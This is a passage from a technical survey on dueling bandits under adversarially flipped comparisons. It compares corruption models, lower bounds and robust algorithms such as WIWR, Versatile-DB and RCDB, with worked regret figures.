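A pre-action adversary has to prepare the results of all nine of the winner's comparisons. If every prepared flip counts, it uses 0.9 flips per round and runs out after 111 rounds. It can last longer on a problem where fewer comparisons reveal the winner. Suppose X and Y both beat the remaining eight arms with probability 0.6, and the better of the two beats the other with probability 0.6. Only the comparison between X and Y shows which is best, so 0.1 flips per round are enough.

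| Adversary | What it hides | Flips per round | Rounds until the budget runs out | Regret under random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-action | The winner's lead over nine rivals | 0.9 | 111 | 20 |
| Pre-action | The winner's lead over one rival | 0.1 | 1,000 | 180 |
| Post-action | The winner's lead over nine rivals | 0.02 | 5,000 | 900 |

The pre-action adversary can't force the full 180, because a learner can see that eight of the arms lose to both X and Y and stop playing them. That leaves the 100 from the two-arm argument. No strategy can guarantee less than the 900 in the last row.

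The pre-action and post-action adversaries differ in power because of how their flips are counted, not when they act. A pre-action adversary could prepare the post-action adversary's response to every possible pair, and the learner would see exactly the same answers. However, every flip it prepared would count toward its total, instead of only the one the learner sees. If unseen flips did not count, the two adversaries would be equally powerful.

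The right way to count flips depends on the attack. Di and colleagues argue that real adversaries usually know which options the learner has chosen, as someone labeling a pair of answers does. A seller who plants fake reviews before a site decides which products to compare is closer to the pre-action model, and many of those reviews will be wasted.

### One attack, several values of C

The same attack can have very different budgets in different papers because they measure corruption differently. In the ten-arm example, suppose the adversary picks one round in six at random and reverses every comparison the winner won in that round. The winner's observed win rate falls from 60 to 50 percent against all nine rivals. If the attack lasts 5,000 rounds and the learner picks pairs at random, the regret is 900 however corruption is measured.

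| What counts towards C | Where it is used | Average value of C | Regret per unit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flipped result, seen or unseen | Agarwal and colleagues' definition | 4,500 | 0.2 |
| Flipped results involving the Condorcet winner, seen or unseen | Agarwal and colleagues' bound; Saha and Gaillard | 4,500 | 0.2 |
| The largest change in each round | Ordinary bandits with a pre-action adversary | 833 | 1.1 |
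| Flips of answers that the learner observed | Di and colleagues | 100 | 9 |

The first two values agree only because this adversary does not reverse comparisons between losing arms. If it did, the first value would rise but the second would not.

With K arms, one corrupted round can contain up to K(K − 1)/2 flips (45 for ten arms), of which K − 1 (9 for ten arms) involve the winner. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their measure adds up all the flips in a round, while the ordinary-bandit papers they build on take only the largest change. Comparing their K²C/Δ directly with the KC in those papers therefore understates the difference. If the adversary reverses all the winner's results in each corrupted round, writing K²C/Δ in terms of the number of corrupted rounds adds another factor of K − 1.

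Guarantees carry over from post-action to pre-action adversaries, but not the reverse. Di and colleagues' guarantee for observed flips also covers a pre-action adversary, because such an adversary prepares at least as many flips as are observed. Saha and Gaillard's corruption term of 4C does not extend to a post-action adversary, which can force a regret of 9C with ten arms.

This also explains the factors of K. When C counts only observed flips, KC is unavoidable. When C also counts unseen flips, the known lower bound is C, and Saha and Gaillard's algorithm matches it up to a constant. The K²C/Δ of Agarwal and colleagues therefore comes from their algorithm and proof. Their guarantee is stronger in one respect, though, because it holds with high probability, while Saha and Gaillard's holds in expectation.

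Flips between two losing arms do not enter the bound of Agarwal and colleagues, who warn that this may surprise some readers. Their algorithm keeps one arm as its current favorite and plays randomly chosen challengers against it. A challenger takes over when it has won most of its comparisons with the favorite. Flips between two losing arms can decide which of them is the favorite for a while. But when the best arm is the challenger, whether it takes over depends only on its own comparisons with the favorite. The number of rounds with a wrong favorite therefore depends on flips in the best arm's comparisons, and once the best arm is the favorite, every comparison involves it.

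### Regret on true and on corrupted preferences

Saha and Gaillard's proof shows how much depends on whether regret uses the true or the corrupted preferences. In their halved units, a round's regret is the winner's average chance of beating the two chosen arms, minus one half. Call the total R. Now compute the same total from the corrupted results and call it R̃. In a round without flips in the winner's comparisons, the two agree on average. In any other round they differ by at most 1, so

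R ≤ R̃ + C.

The proof uses this inequality twice. The algorithm's logarithmic guarantee, L, depends on frequent play of losing arms leading to high regret. Corrupted results weaken this link, but the inequality limits the effect to at most C, so R̃ ≤ L + C. Converting back to true preferences adds another C, giving R ≤ L + 2C. The 2C term becomes 4C in full units.

The argument also works if C counts corrupted rounds instead of flips, because each round can contribute at most 1 to the difference no matter how many results the adversary reverses in it. For the same reason, no factor of K appears.

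Converting corrupted regret to true regret can add the full C. If a learner plays the worse of two arms against itself throughout the coin-toss attack, its corrupted regret is zero. With 100 flips, C is 100, and so is the learner's true regret in halved units.

Zimmert and Seldin's square-root guarantee for ordinary bandits is of order L + √(CL), but it bounds regret before the conversion to true regret. For two arms with a gap of 0.1 over a million rounds, L is about 138, ignoring constants. With 10,000 flips, the square-root term is about 1,200, but converting to true regret can add another 10,000.

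Zhao and Tan (2026) still use this form in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, where they prove upper bounds for ordinary linear bandits with a corruption term that grows like √C. The linear lower bound rules out such a guarantee for regret on the true rewards. Zhao and Tan also prove that on some problems with a smallest gap of Δ, regret is at least of order √(C/Δ), as long as this does not exceed √T. A smaller gap therefore makes corruption add more regret here, whereas the gap cancels out of the masking bound for true regret. With infinitely many actions, a √C corruption term is not always achievable. In one of their examples, about √T units of corruption force regret of order C^(2/3).

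Corrupted regret is a sensible measure if the altered answers reflect real changes in what people want, rather than fraud.

### The arm with the best average

All of these bounds measure an arm by its chance of beating the best arm. If preferences can change arbitrarily from round to round, there may be no arm that beats all the others in every round. We can still compare the learner with any fixed arm by adding up that arm's chances of beating the arms the learner played. Saha and Gaillard's guarantee of order √(KT) applies in this setting.

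The alternative is to compare the learner with the Borda winner, judged over the whole game. Regret is then the shortfall of the two chosen arms in Borda score, their average chance of beating the other arms. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, proved that this regret must be at least of order

K^(1/3)T^(2/3).

For ten arms and a million rounds, that is about 21,500, against about 3,200 for √(KT), ignoring constants in both.

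The construction divides the arms into a strong half and a weak half. Arms in the same half are evenly matched, and strong arms beat weak ones with probability 0.9. The strong arms have Borda scores of about 0.7, and the weak arms have scores of about 0.3. One hidden strong arm beats the weak arms with probability 0.9 + ε, which raises its Borda score by about ε/2.

Comparing two strong arms costs little but gives no information, since the result is always a fair coin toss. To find the hidden arm, the learner has to play strong arms against weak ones, and each of these comparisons adds about 0.4 to the regret. Detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons for each of the K/2 strong arms, so the search costs about K/ε². If the learner gives up and settles on some other strong arm, it loses about ε per round, or εT in total. Its regret is therefore at least of the order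 of

the smaller of εT and K/ε².

The two are equal when ε is (K/T)^(1/3), about 0.02 for ten arms and a million rounds, and this gives the bound above.

The preference matrix in this example never changes and nobody flips any answers, so the T^(2/3) rate comes entirely from defining the best arm by its Borda score. Under a head-to-head definition, every strong arm is as good as the hidden one, because none of them loses to any other arm more than half the time, and a learner that plays any of them has no regret. A learner can find out how an arm does against its current opponent by playing the two against each other, but to learn the arm's Borda score, it must also test the arm against opponents it would otherwise avoid.

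Saha and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches the lower bound. Its regret guarantee is 6(K log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3) in halved units, or about 171,000 for ten arms over a million rounds. That is 0.17 per round, not far below the loss of about 0.22 from random play in the example.

Regret is smaller if one arm's average Borda score so far stays at least Δ above every other arm's throughout the game. Preferences can otherwise change freely. In this case, the lower bound is the smaller of ΔT and K/Δ², up to a constant, and a simple algorithm achieves K/Δ² times a logarithmic factor. It compares random pairs until one arm is clearly ahead and then plays only that arm. Dropping weak arms early would not help much, because the learner still needs them as opponents. The corresponding rate in ordinary bandits is K/Δ. With ten arms and a gap of 0.05, K/Δ² is 4,000 and K/Δ is 200.

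Two arms are an exception because the only informative comparison is between the best arm and its rival. Each such comparison adds only about Δ, the gap, to the regret, so the total is of order 1/Δ. The harder rate already applies with three arms.

Borda regret can still grow as T^(2/3) when preferences depend on features. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves a lower bound of order d^(2/3)T^(2/3) with d features and fixed preferences, and gives an algorithm that nearly matches it. When the number of arms K is small, regret can be as low as (d log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

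### Choosing among more than two arms

In many applications people choose among more than two options. Akash and colleagues study a learner that shows m arms at once and sees only which one wins. In their model, the winner is chosen as if by a duel between a random pair of those arms.

For the Condorcet winner, this becomes an ordinary dueling problem if the list is filled with copies of just two arms. Some of the imagined duels are between copies of the same arm, which moves the win rates towards one half. With four places, two for each arm, a 60 percent win rate becomes about 57 percent. The gaps never shrink by more than half, however long the list is, so any dueling algorithm still works with slightly worse constants.

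With Saha and Gaillard's algorithm as the subroutine, regret is at most 8√(KT) + 2 if preferences change from round to round but the Condorcet winner stays the same. If preferences are fixed, regret is of order log T/Δ, summed over the losing arms. The learner need not be told in advance which case applies. Matching lower bounds show that longer lists do not improve either rate in this model.

Akash and colleagues' algorithm for the Borda winner starts by assuming that preferences are fixed. It compares every pair in turn, for about 22,000 rounds with ten arms and a horizon of a million, and then eliminates arms whose scores are clearly too low. Meanwhile, it keeps checking whether later results still agree with the early ones. If they differ too much, it switches permanently to a method designed for changing preferences.

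The algorithm's regret against changing preferences matches the K^(1/3)T^(2/3) lower bound up to logarithmic factors once T exceeds K⁴, which is 10,000 rounds for ten arms. With fixed preferences, its regret is of order K/Δ² for each losing arm, where Δ is now that arm's gap in Borda score, plus the regret from the early comparisons and checks. The paper's lower bound for this case is only log T/Δ per arm. Saha and colleagues' construction shows that the 1/Δ² dependence is sometimes unavoidable for pairs, with a total regret of order K/Δ². But summed over all the arms, the algorithm's guarantee can still be about K times too large.

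### Flipped answers and the Borda winner

None of these papers on the Borda winner gives a lower bound in terms of C. The upper bounds for changing preferences also do not show how regret grows with the number of flips. Di and colleagues note this about the work on Borda regret with features.

Flips between losing arms now matter. In the example with three answers, X has a Borda score of 0.70 and Y has a score of about 0.56. If an adversary reverses all of Z's wins over Y, Y's apparent score rises to 0.70, equal to X's, even though the adversary has changed none of X's comparisons.

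Masking also gives a lower bound when it is applied to Saha and colleagues' construction. Suppose that only observed flips count. Whenever the hidden strong arm meets a weak one, the adversary reverses just enough of its wins to bring the win rate down from 0.9 + ε to 0.9. This takes ε flips per comparison on average, so the budget covers C/ε of these comparisons. The learner does not know which strong arm to test, so it needs about K/2 times as many comparisons between strong and weak arms to exhaust the budget, and each adds about 0.4 to the regret. If it makes far fewer, it cannot identify the best arm and loses about ε per round. The regret is then at least of the order of the smaller of εT and KC/ε. With ε set to √(KC/T), this comes to

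√(KCT),

provided ε is at most 0.1, so that C is no more than T/(100K).

For ten arms, a million rounds and 100 flips, the corruption term is about 32,000, ignoring constant factors. With the same number of flips, the adversary can force a regret of 900 when the goal is the Condorcet winner. The corruption term exceeds the K^(1/3)T^(2/3) term from ordinary noise above about 46 flips.

A learner that knows C can achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors. It compares random pairs for about √(KCT) rounds, or K^(1/3)T^(2/3) if that is larger, and then plays the arm with the best estimated score. The flips can shift each estimate by at most about √(KC/T), which adds about √(KCT) to the regret over T rounds.

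The attack is so effective because only flips during the learner's few informative comparisons count against the adversary. If unseen flips count too, the learner can spread these comparisons randomly over the whole game. A pre-action adversary then has to prepare at least ε flips in every round, or εT in total, to cause a loss of about εT, so the regret this attack forces grows only in proportion to C.

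## Which algorithms come close to the limit, and how?

Algorithms designed for uncorrupted comparisons can do far worse than the lower bounds require. Agarwal and colleagues showed that on the order of log T/Δ flips can make the regret of four well-known algorithms grow in proportion to T. Their adversary masks the better of two arms, as described earlier, by making a 60 percent win rate look like 40 percent.

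Two of the four, Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean, permanently drop an arm once it seems clearly worse than another. With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, an algorithm as fast as the lower bound for uncorrupted comparisons allows would need about 690 comparisons to drop an arm. The adversary flips one in five of them, so about 138 flips are enough to eliminate X. The algorithm then plays Y against itself for the remaining rounds, and its regret is close to 200,000. The masking argument shows only that 138 flips must cause a regret of 138.

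The other two algorithms, RUCB and RMED, never drop an arm. RUCB (Relative Upper Confidence Bound) keeps an optimistic estimate of each arm's chance of beating each other arm, and treats an arm as possibly the best as long as all its estimates are at least one half. But an arm that seems to be losing gets only about (log T)/Δ² comparisons over the whole game, and the adversary can corrupt all of them. With two arms, even a pre-action adversary can do this, because it can work out from the past answers when X will next meet Y.

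### Promoting a chosen arm

*Dueling Bandit*, by Lyu, Yang and colleagues, studies a post-action adversary that tries to make RUCB play a target arm, which may be the worst of all. The adversary interferes only in comparisons that involve the target and does not need to know any true win rates. With K arms, it needs on the order of K log T flips to make the target fill all but about K² log T of the slots. In simulations over 500,000 rounds, the target was the weakest of ten arms, with a true win rate of only 5 percent against the best arm. The number of flips grew at about the predicted logarithmic rate, while RUCB's regret grew linearly.

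Their defense, AA-RUCB, has to be given an upper limit A on the number of flips. If two arms have met N times, A flips can move the observed win rate by at most A/N. AA-RUCB therefore makes RUCB's estimates more optimistic by an extra margin of

αA√(log t)/(K²N),

where t is the current round and α is a constant that the user chooses. For fixed gaps, the resulting regret is of order K² log T + A√(log T). Here every slot filled by an arm other than the best counts as one point.

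This guarantee takes a very long time to become useful, because the extra margin is smaller than A/N until round exp(K⁴/α²) and the theorem adds all earlier rounds to the regret. With α = 0.6, the value in the simulations, that is more than 10¹⁹ rounds even for two arms. For ten arms after 500,000 rounds, the margin covers only about 2 percent of the distortion that A flips could cause. The simulated regret still grew more slowly than T with a budget of about 7,000 flips, but the theorem does not explain why. A margin of A/N from the start would remove the delay, but the same analysis would then give a corruption term of order K²A/Δ.

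### A champion that any arm can challenge

Agarwal and colleagues designed WIWR (Winner Isolation With Recourse) to avoid both weaknesses of the ordinary algorithms. It never eliminates an arm, and it chooses one arm of each pair at random, so a pre-action adversary can't predict the pair. Random challengers compete to replace the current favorite.

The algorithm runs in epochs, each up to about four times as long as the one before. At the start of an epoch, it sets each arm's chance of being the challenger in proportion to one over the square of its estimated gap, because close rivals need more comparisons. If the estimates are right, Y, with a gap of 0.1, is the challenger nine times as often as Z, with a gap of 0.3. Even an arm that looks much worse than the best keeps a minimum expected number of comparisons in every epoch, so the algorithm can correct its estimate if flips caused the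 arm's bad record.

WIWR estimates the gaps using only the latest epoch. A burst of flips at the start of the game therefore stops affecting the estimates once the epoch ends, and a later epoch is so long that the same number of flips has little effect. The algorithm doesn't need to know C. With high probability, its regret is at most of order

K²C/Δ + the sum of K²/Δᵢ² + the sum of log T/Δᵢ,

up to logarithmic factors, where the sums run over the losing arms and Δ is the smallest gap.

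The factors in the first term come from three steps of the proof. X's lead over a rival grows by about 2Δ per comparison, and each flip reduces it by 2, so C flips can keep X from becoming or remaining the favorite in about C/Δ comparisons. After each such failure, about K rounds pass before X is the challenger again, so the wrong arm is the favorite for about KC/Δ rounds. Those rounds also distort the estimated gaps of the other arms, and the proof adds another factor of K to account for this.

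For the three answers and 100 flips, K²C/Δ is 9,000, but the constants make the actual guarantee much weaker. With a million rounds and 95 percent confidence, the first epoch lasts more than 300,000 rounds. WIWR picks its challengers uniformly during that time, so the regret exceeds 40,000 even if X is the favorite throughout and no comparisons are flipped.

Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the factor of 1/Δ is necessary, and whether stronger assumptions, such as a full ranking or the Bradley-Terry model, would improve the corruption term.

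### Two bandit algorithms playing each other

Saha and Gaillard answered much of this question without stronger assumptions. Their algorithm, Versatile-DB, runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, one to pick the left arm and one to pick the right. The copy whose arm loses the comparison receives a loss of 1, and the other receives 0.

An ordinary bandit algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss from always playing the best arm. Suppose the left copy plays Y and the right copy plays Z.

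| | Expected loss | Expected loss with X instead | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left copy (Y against Z) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Right copy (Z against Y) | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The sum of 0.40 is the strong regret of playing Y against Z. The two always agree. One of the arms must lose, so the actual losses add up to 1. If the copies play arms a and b, then X would have lost to b with probability 1/2 − Δ_b and to a with probability 1/2 − Δ_a. The two regrets therefore add up to

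1 − (1/2 − Δ_a) − (1/2 − Δ_b) = Δ_a + Δ_b.

In Saha and Gaillard's halved units, the dueling regret is the average of the regrets of the two copies of the bandit algorithm, so a bound for that algorithm also gives a bound for duels. The algorithm has to handle changing losses, however, because each copy's losses depend on what the other copy plays, and that changes as the other copy learns. Earlier researchers had used this reduction to get regret of order √(KT), or had applied it to preferences that come from numerical utilities. Saha and Gaillard combined it with an algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin that works for arbitrary losses and still achieves logarithmic regret when one arm is consistently best.

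That algorithm estimates every arm's total loss, including in rounds when it did not play the arm. If it plays an arm with probability 1/100 and the arm loses, it adds 100 to the arm's estimated loss, which makes up on average for the 99 rounds in which it did not play the arm. After t rounds, it plays each arm with probability roughly proportional to t divided by the square of the arm's estimated excess loss. An arm that falls behind by Δ per round has an excess of about Δt, so its probability is about 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds, this adds up to about (log T)/Δ² plays, each of which adds Δ to the regret.

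The same reasoning suggests why flips do limited damage. If unseen flips count toward the budget, C flips can shift an arm's estimated total loss by only about C on average. They can hide a difference of Δ per round for about C/Δ rounds, which adds about C to the regret, so the gap cancels as in the masking argument. The proof described earlier gives a corruption term of 4C in full units. For the three answers over a million rounds, 100 flips raise the regret guarantee from about 1,950 to about 2,350.

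The factor K²/Δ is therefore unnecessary for expected regret, and Versatile-DB tolerates more flips than WIWR, whose guarantee is useful only if C is well below ΔT/K², which is about 11,000 in the example. But Saha and Gaillard's result does not show how small the corruption term can be in a guarantee that holds with high probability. They also point out, citing Auer and Chiang's result for ordinary bandits, that no algorithm can have optimal high-probability bounds for both fixed and arbitrarily changing losses, so an algorithm that handles both must have extra logarithmic factors in its bounds.

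In simulations with ten arms, Saha and Gaillard flipped each answer with probability 20 or 40 percent. Versatile-DB had lower regret than RUCB, RMED and two other algorithms, but Saha and Gaillard did not test WIWR. Random flips at these rates shrink every gap to 60 and 20 percent of its size, respectively. This makes the problem harder but never makes a worse arm look better, so these experiments provide little evidence of resistance to an adversary.

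### Giving less weight to uncertain comparisons

Di and colleagues use a different defense against a post-action adversary. Their algorithm, RCDB (Robust Contextual Dueling Bandits), must be given C. It estimates the d reward weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the observed answers most probable. A comparison between two arms provides information about the features in which they differ. If the learner has rarely compared arms that differ in this way, it has few other answers to offset a false one, so a single flipped answer can shift the estimate a long way.

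RCDB measures this risk by the uncertainty u of a comparison. Let φ be the difference between the two arms' feature vectors, and let the matrix Σ record how much the learner has explored each direction so far:

u = √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where Σ = λI + κ · (the sum of wφφᵀ over past comparisons).

Here w is the weight of each past comparison, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable at the start. With one feature and n past comparisons of full weight between arms that differ by one unit, u is 1/√(λ + κn), so it falls as data accumulate. The weight of a new comparison is

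w = min(1, α/u).

The weights limit the harm from each flip. Measured on a scale set by Σ, a flipped answer shifts the fit by at most w·u, which is never more than α. Together, C flips shift it by at most αC, whichever answers the adversary chooses. The total estimation error β is then at most of order

√(d/κ) + αC,

up to logarithmic factors. The first part is ordinary noise.

In each round, RCDB plays the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus β times the pair's uncertainty. This rule keeps the regret of a round below 2βu, so it remains to add up the uncertainties. Each comparison reduces later uncertainty, and as a result the sum of wu² over the whole game is at most of order d/κ. In rounds with full weight, this limits the sum of u to √(dT/κ). In the other rounds w equals α/u, so u equals wu²/α, and the sum is at most d/(κα). The total regret is therefore of order

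β · (√(dT/κ) + d/(κα)).

Di and colleagues set α to √(d/κ)/C, which makes the harm from flips, αC, as large as the noise. The error β is then of order √(d/κ), and the two terms in the regret bound become d√T/κ and dC/κ. If α were ten times as large, the flips would dominate β and the √T term would be about ten times as large. If α were a tenth as large, RCDB would discount so many honest answers that the dC term would be ten times as large.

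For example, with eight features, 100 flips, a logistic link and a parameter vector of length at most 1, α is about 0.087. The uncertainty of the first comparison can be as high as 2, which would give it a weight of only 0.044. Later comparisons in directions that are already well explored get a weight of 1.

Without such weights, the error from flips multiplies the √T term. Di and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm for ordinary linear bandits whose regret is of order dC√T. With eight features (d), a million rounds (T) and 100 flips (C), dC√T is 800,000, compared with 8,800 for d√T + dC.

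### A refinement for the logistic curve

RCDB treats every comparison as if it took place on the flattest part of the link function. For the logistic curve, this can be very pessimistic. If the reward weights have length at most B, two rewards can differ by up to 2B, and

1/κ = 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B),

which is 9.5 for B = 1 and 405 for B = 3. But once the learner has found good arms, it mostly compares arms with similar rewards, where the slope is close to 0.25.

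RCDB-S makes use of this. For each pair it plays, it computes the largest reward difference that is still plausible and takes the curve's slope at that difference or κ, whichever is larger. It then uses this value instead of κ to record how much the comparison reveals. This replaces the d√T/κ term in the regret bound with dB^1.5√T, but adds a term of order d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ) that does not depend on T. The table gives the terms for eight features, a million rounds and 100 flips, without constants and logarithmic factors.

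| | B = 1 | B = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| RCDB, √T term | 76,000 | 3.2 million |
| RCDB, corruption term | 7,600 | 324,000 |
| RCDB-S, √T term | 8,000 | 42,000 |
| RCDB-S, corruption term | 7,600 | 973,000 |
| RCDB-S, term independent of T | 6,400 | 95 million |

RCDB-S has a much better guarantee than RCDB when B = 1. When B = 3, its guarantee is useless for a game of this length, because the bound exceeds 12 million, the most regret any learner can have when rewards differ by at most 6. If we leave out the flips, RCDB-S's bound falls below RCDB's only after roughly 900 million rounds. The refinement therefore matters when the game is very long or the reward range is moderate.

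### How RCDB does in simulations

Di and colleagues tested RCDB, but not RCDB-S, on a problem with five features and 32 arms. They drew the reward weights at random, scaled them to length 2 and used the logistic link. They averaged the regret over ten runs, each with 2,000 rounds and 45 flipped comparisons.

Experiments compared RCDB with three algorithms that have no protection against flipped answers (MaxInP, CoLSTIM and MaxPairUCB) under four attacks. The first attack flipped the first 45 answers, and the second flipped answers at random. The third flipped an answer only if the better arm had won, so that none of its flips corrected a mistake. The fourth made a chosen inferior arm win its comparisons. RCDB had the lowest regret under all four attacks. CoLSTIM came closest to RCDB under the first two attacks but did worst under the fourth.

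The comparison with MaxPairUCB is the most informative because MaxPairUCB chooses pairs by the same rule as RCDB and differs mainly in giving every answer full weight. Di and colleagues tuned the other algorithms separately for each attack but kept RCDB's settings the same throughout. However, those settings depended on the true number of flips, which a real learner would rarely know.

In a second experiment, the first C answers were flipped, with C ranging from 20 to 200, or 1 to 10 percent of the total. RCDB's regret grew roughly linearly with C and stayed below that of the other algorithms. The theory does not guarantee such good results over so few rounds. With B = 2, 1/κ is about 57, so the d√T/κ term in the regret bound is more than 12,000 even before constants and the corruption term, while choosing arms at random would give an expected regret of at most 8,000.

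### Answers that arrive late

*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* extends the weighting idea to a learner that also receives its answers late. Some relevant features, such as how long a user spends reading the results, become visible only after the learner has chosen. These features are called post-serving context. The paper's algorithm, RCDP-UCB, learns to predict them from the information available beforehand. It also gives less weight to comparisons that flips or delays could distort.

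The regret is of order d(√T + C + D), where D measures the delays. D grows with the average delay if delays are random, and with the square root of the total delay over all rounds if an adversary chooses them. The algorithm does not need to know which case applies. With eight features, a million rounds and an average delay of 50 rounds, the d√T term is 8,000, while the delay term is about 400 for random delays and about 57,000 for adversarial ones, ignoring constants. Adversarial delays can therefore add much more regret than ordinary noise. For adversarial delays without post-serving context, the paper's lower bounds come within a factor of √d of this guarantee.

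### The bounds side by side

For K arms that share no features, RCDB's corruption term is KC/κ, which matches the lower bound for a post-action adversary in its dependence on K and C. But this result assumes that win probabilities come from hidden rewards. None of these algorithms has a guarantee of order KC against a post-action adversary for every preference matrix with a Condorcet winner.

The table compares the regret due to corruption, without logarithmic factors except for AA-RUCB.

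| Algorithm | Adversary | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIWR | Pre-action, unseen flips count | K²C/Δ, with high probability | C |
| Versatile-DB | Pre-action, unseen flips count | 4C, in expectation | C |
| AA-RUCB | Post-action, at most A flips | A√(log T)/Δ after the long wait, counting slots without the best arm | KA/Δ in the same units, if all gaps are equal |
| RCDB | Post-action | dC/κ | dC/κ for a linear link function and long enough games |
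| RCDB-S | Post-action, logistic link | dBC/κ | dC, with the right dependence on κ unknown |
| RCDP-UCB | Up to C corruptions, plus adversarial delays | d(C + D) | Within a factor of √d, without post-serving context |

AA-RUCB's upper bound has no factor of K, but it does not contradict the lower bound because it holds only when √(log T) is at least K²/α.

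## What does it cost not to know how many comparisons are corrupted?

RCDB comes close to the lower bound against a post-action adversary, but only if it is given the corruption budget C, which anyone collecting comparisons from strangers is unlikely to know. With at most about √T flips, a learner that isn't given C can still match this regret to within a constant factor. With more flips, no such learner can achieve both near-optimal regret on uncorrupted comparisons and sublinear regret on corrupted ones.

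### Why an efficient learner is easy to fool

When comparisons are uncorrupted, a learner keeps its regret low by rarely playing losing arms. A post-action adversary therefore has to corrupt only the few comparisons that could reveal a mistake.

In a clean world, X beats Y with probability 1/2 + Δ, nobody flips any answers, and the learner's expected regret is R. Each comparison of X with Y adds Δ to the regret, so the learner makes at most R/Δ of them on average. In a corrupted world, Y beats X with probability 1/2 + Δ, but the adversary reverses enough of Y's wins to make X appear to win that often. This takes 2Δ flips per comparison on average. The learner sees the same answers in both worlds, so it makes no more than R/Δ of these comparisons in the corrupted world either. The adversary can therefore keep up the disguise for the whole game with an average of at most

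2Δ · R/Δ = 2R flips.

As in the earlier masking argument, the regrets in the two worlds add up to 2Δ in every round, so regret in the corrupted world is at least 2ΔT − R.

Suppose a learner plays a million rounds with a gap of 0.1 and has a regret of 1,000 without corruption. It compares X with Y at most 10,000 times on average. The adversary reverses one in three of Y's wins, about 2,000 flips, or 0.2 percent of rounds. The learner then spends nearly all the other rounds playing X against itself, and its regret is at least 199,000 out of a possible 200,000.

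If the limit on flips is strict, the adversary needs about twice as many flips. In at least half of all runs, the clean regret is at most twice its average, so the adversary has at most 20,000 comparisons to corrupt. A limit of 4,300 flips is almost always enough for these comparisons, and regret in those runs is at least 198,000.

With more arms, the attack needs fewer flips. Suppose X beats nine other arms with probability 0.6 and those nine are evenly matched. A learner with a regret of 1,000 gives the nine at most 10,000 slots, so at least one of them fills no more than 1,111 on average. In the corrupted world, that arm beats all the others with probability 0.6. Hiding this takes at most 0.2 flips per comparison involving that arm, or about 222 in total, and the regret is again close to 200,000.

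### What protection costs

With two arms, a learner designed to tolerate up to 2,000 flips can play X against Y until one is ahead by 5,000 wins, and then play only the leader. Each flip changes the lead by 2, so 2,000 flips shift it by at most 4,000, which leaves a margin of 1,000 for random variation. If no comparisons are flipped, this takes about 25,000 comparisons and the regret is 2,500. If the adversary uses all its flips, the regret is at most about 4,500.

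That is far better than 199,000, but an ordinary learner's regret on the same uncorrupted answers could be as low as about 70. Some extra regret is unavoidable for a learner that must withstand C flips. By the argument above, C flips can cause a learner to fail if its clean regret is C/2 or less, while the rule just described has a clean regret of C plus an allowance for noise.

A learner that knows how large an attack would be, but not whether one will happen, still has to decide whether to accept more regret for protection it may not need. The proof uses only two cases, one with no flips and one with about 2R, so it also applies to a learner that knows there will be either no flips or exactly that many.

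### The theorems behind the trade-off

The two-world argument comes from ordinary bandits with numerical rewards. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proves it for two arms with two features. Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R on uncorrupted problems with probability at least 1 − δ, where R is at most T/16. Then on some problem, a corruption budget of 2R causes regret of order T, also with probability at least 1 − δ.

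*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) extended this to d features. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most R on every uncorrupted problem, then corruption of order R/d is enough to make its expected regret grow in proportion to T on some problem. The proof uses d arms, one with a reward of 1/4 and the rest with 1/8. The learner must play at least one of the weaker arms only rarely. In the corrupted problem, that arm's true reward is 3/8, and the adversary lowers it to 1/8 whenever the learner plays it. Since the best possible regret without corruption is of order d√T, an algorithm that achieves it can have regret proportional to T once corruption reaches order √T.

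*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) proves two older results, with weaker conclusions, for a pre-action adversary. The first applies to two-armed bandit algorithms whose expected regret without corruption is at most a constant times log T/Δ. For any exponents 0 < p < q < 1, there is a budget C between T^p and T^q and a problem with corruption at most C on which such an algorithm has regret at least of order C with constant probability. The second result allows regret without corruption to be of order (log T)^(1+b)/Δ, with b < 1. Expected regret under corruption, counting runs with negative regret as zero, is then at least of order T^(p−δ) for every δ > 0.

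The adversary in these proofs makes the better arm look worse for the first C rounds and then stops. An algorithm with logarithmic regret rarely tests the arm that looks worse. For a suitable C, it makes only a constant number of tests during the next 2C rounds, too few to detect in time that the attack has ended. Lykouris and colleagues measure regret on the corrupted rewards, so the algorithm gains up to about 1.1ΔC during the attack and then loses about 1.9ΔC, for a net regret of around 0.8ΔC.

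The two theorems matter mainly for corrupted regret, because masking already gives a lower bound of order C on every algorithm's regret on the true rewards. They are consistent with Zimmert and Seldin's square-root guarantee, which bounds an average over runs, so large gains in some runs can offset large losses in others.

### Guessing a tolerance threshold

Di and colleagues adapt RCDB to an unknown C by replacing it with a guess, C̄, which they call the tolerance threshold. The algorithm sets its weights and its allowance for estimation error as if the adversary had C̄ flips. If the true number is no larger than the threshold, then with high probability the regret is at most of order

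(d√T + dC̄)/κ,

up to logarithmic factors. If the true number is larger, their theorem guarantees only that regret is at most of order T, which is true of any learner when rewards are bounded.

The table shows these guarantees for eight features and a million rounds, without constants, logarithmic factors or the factor 1/κ.

| Actual flips | RCDB knows C | Threshold of 1,000 | Threshold of 10,000 |
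|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 88,000 |
| 100 | 8,800 | 16,000 | 88,000 |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 88,000 |
| 10,000 | 88,000 | No useful guarantee | 88,000 |
| 100,000 | 808,000 | No useful guarantee | No useful guarantee |

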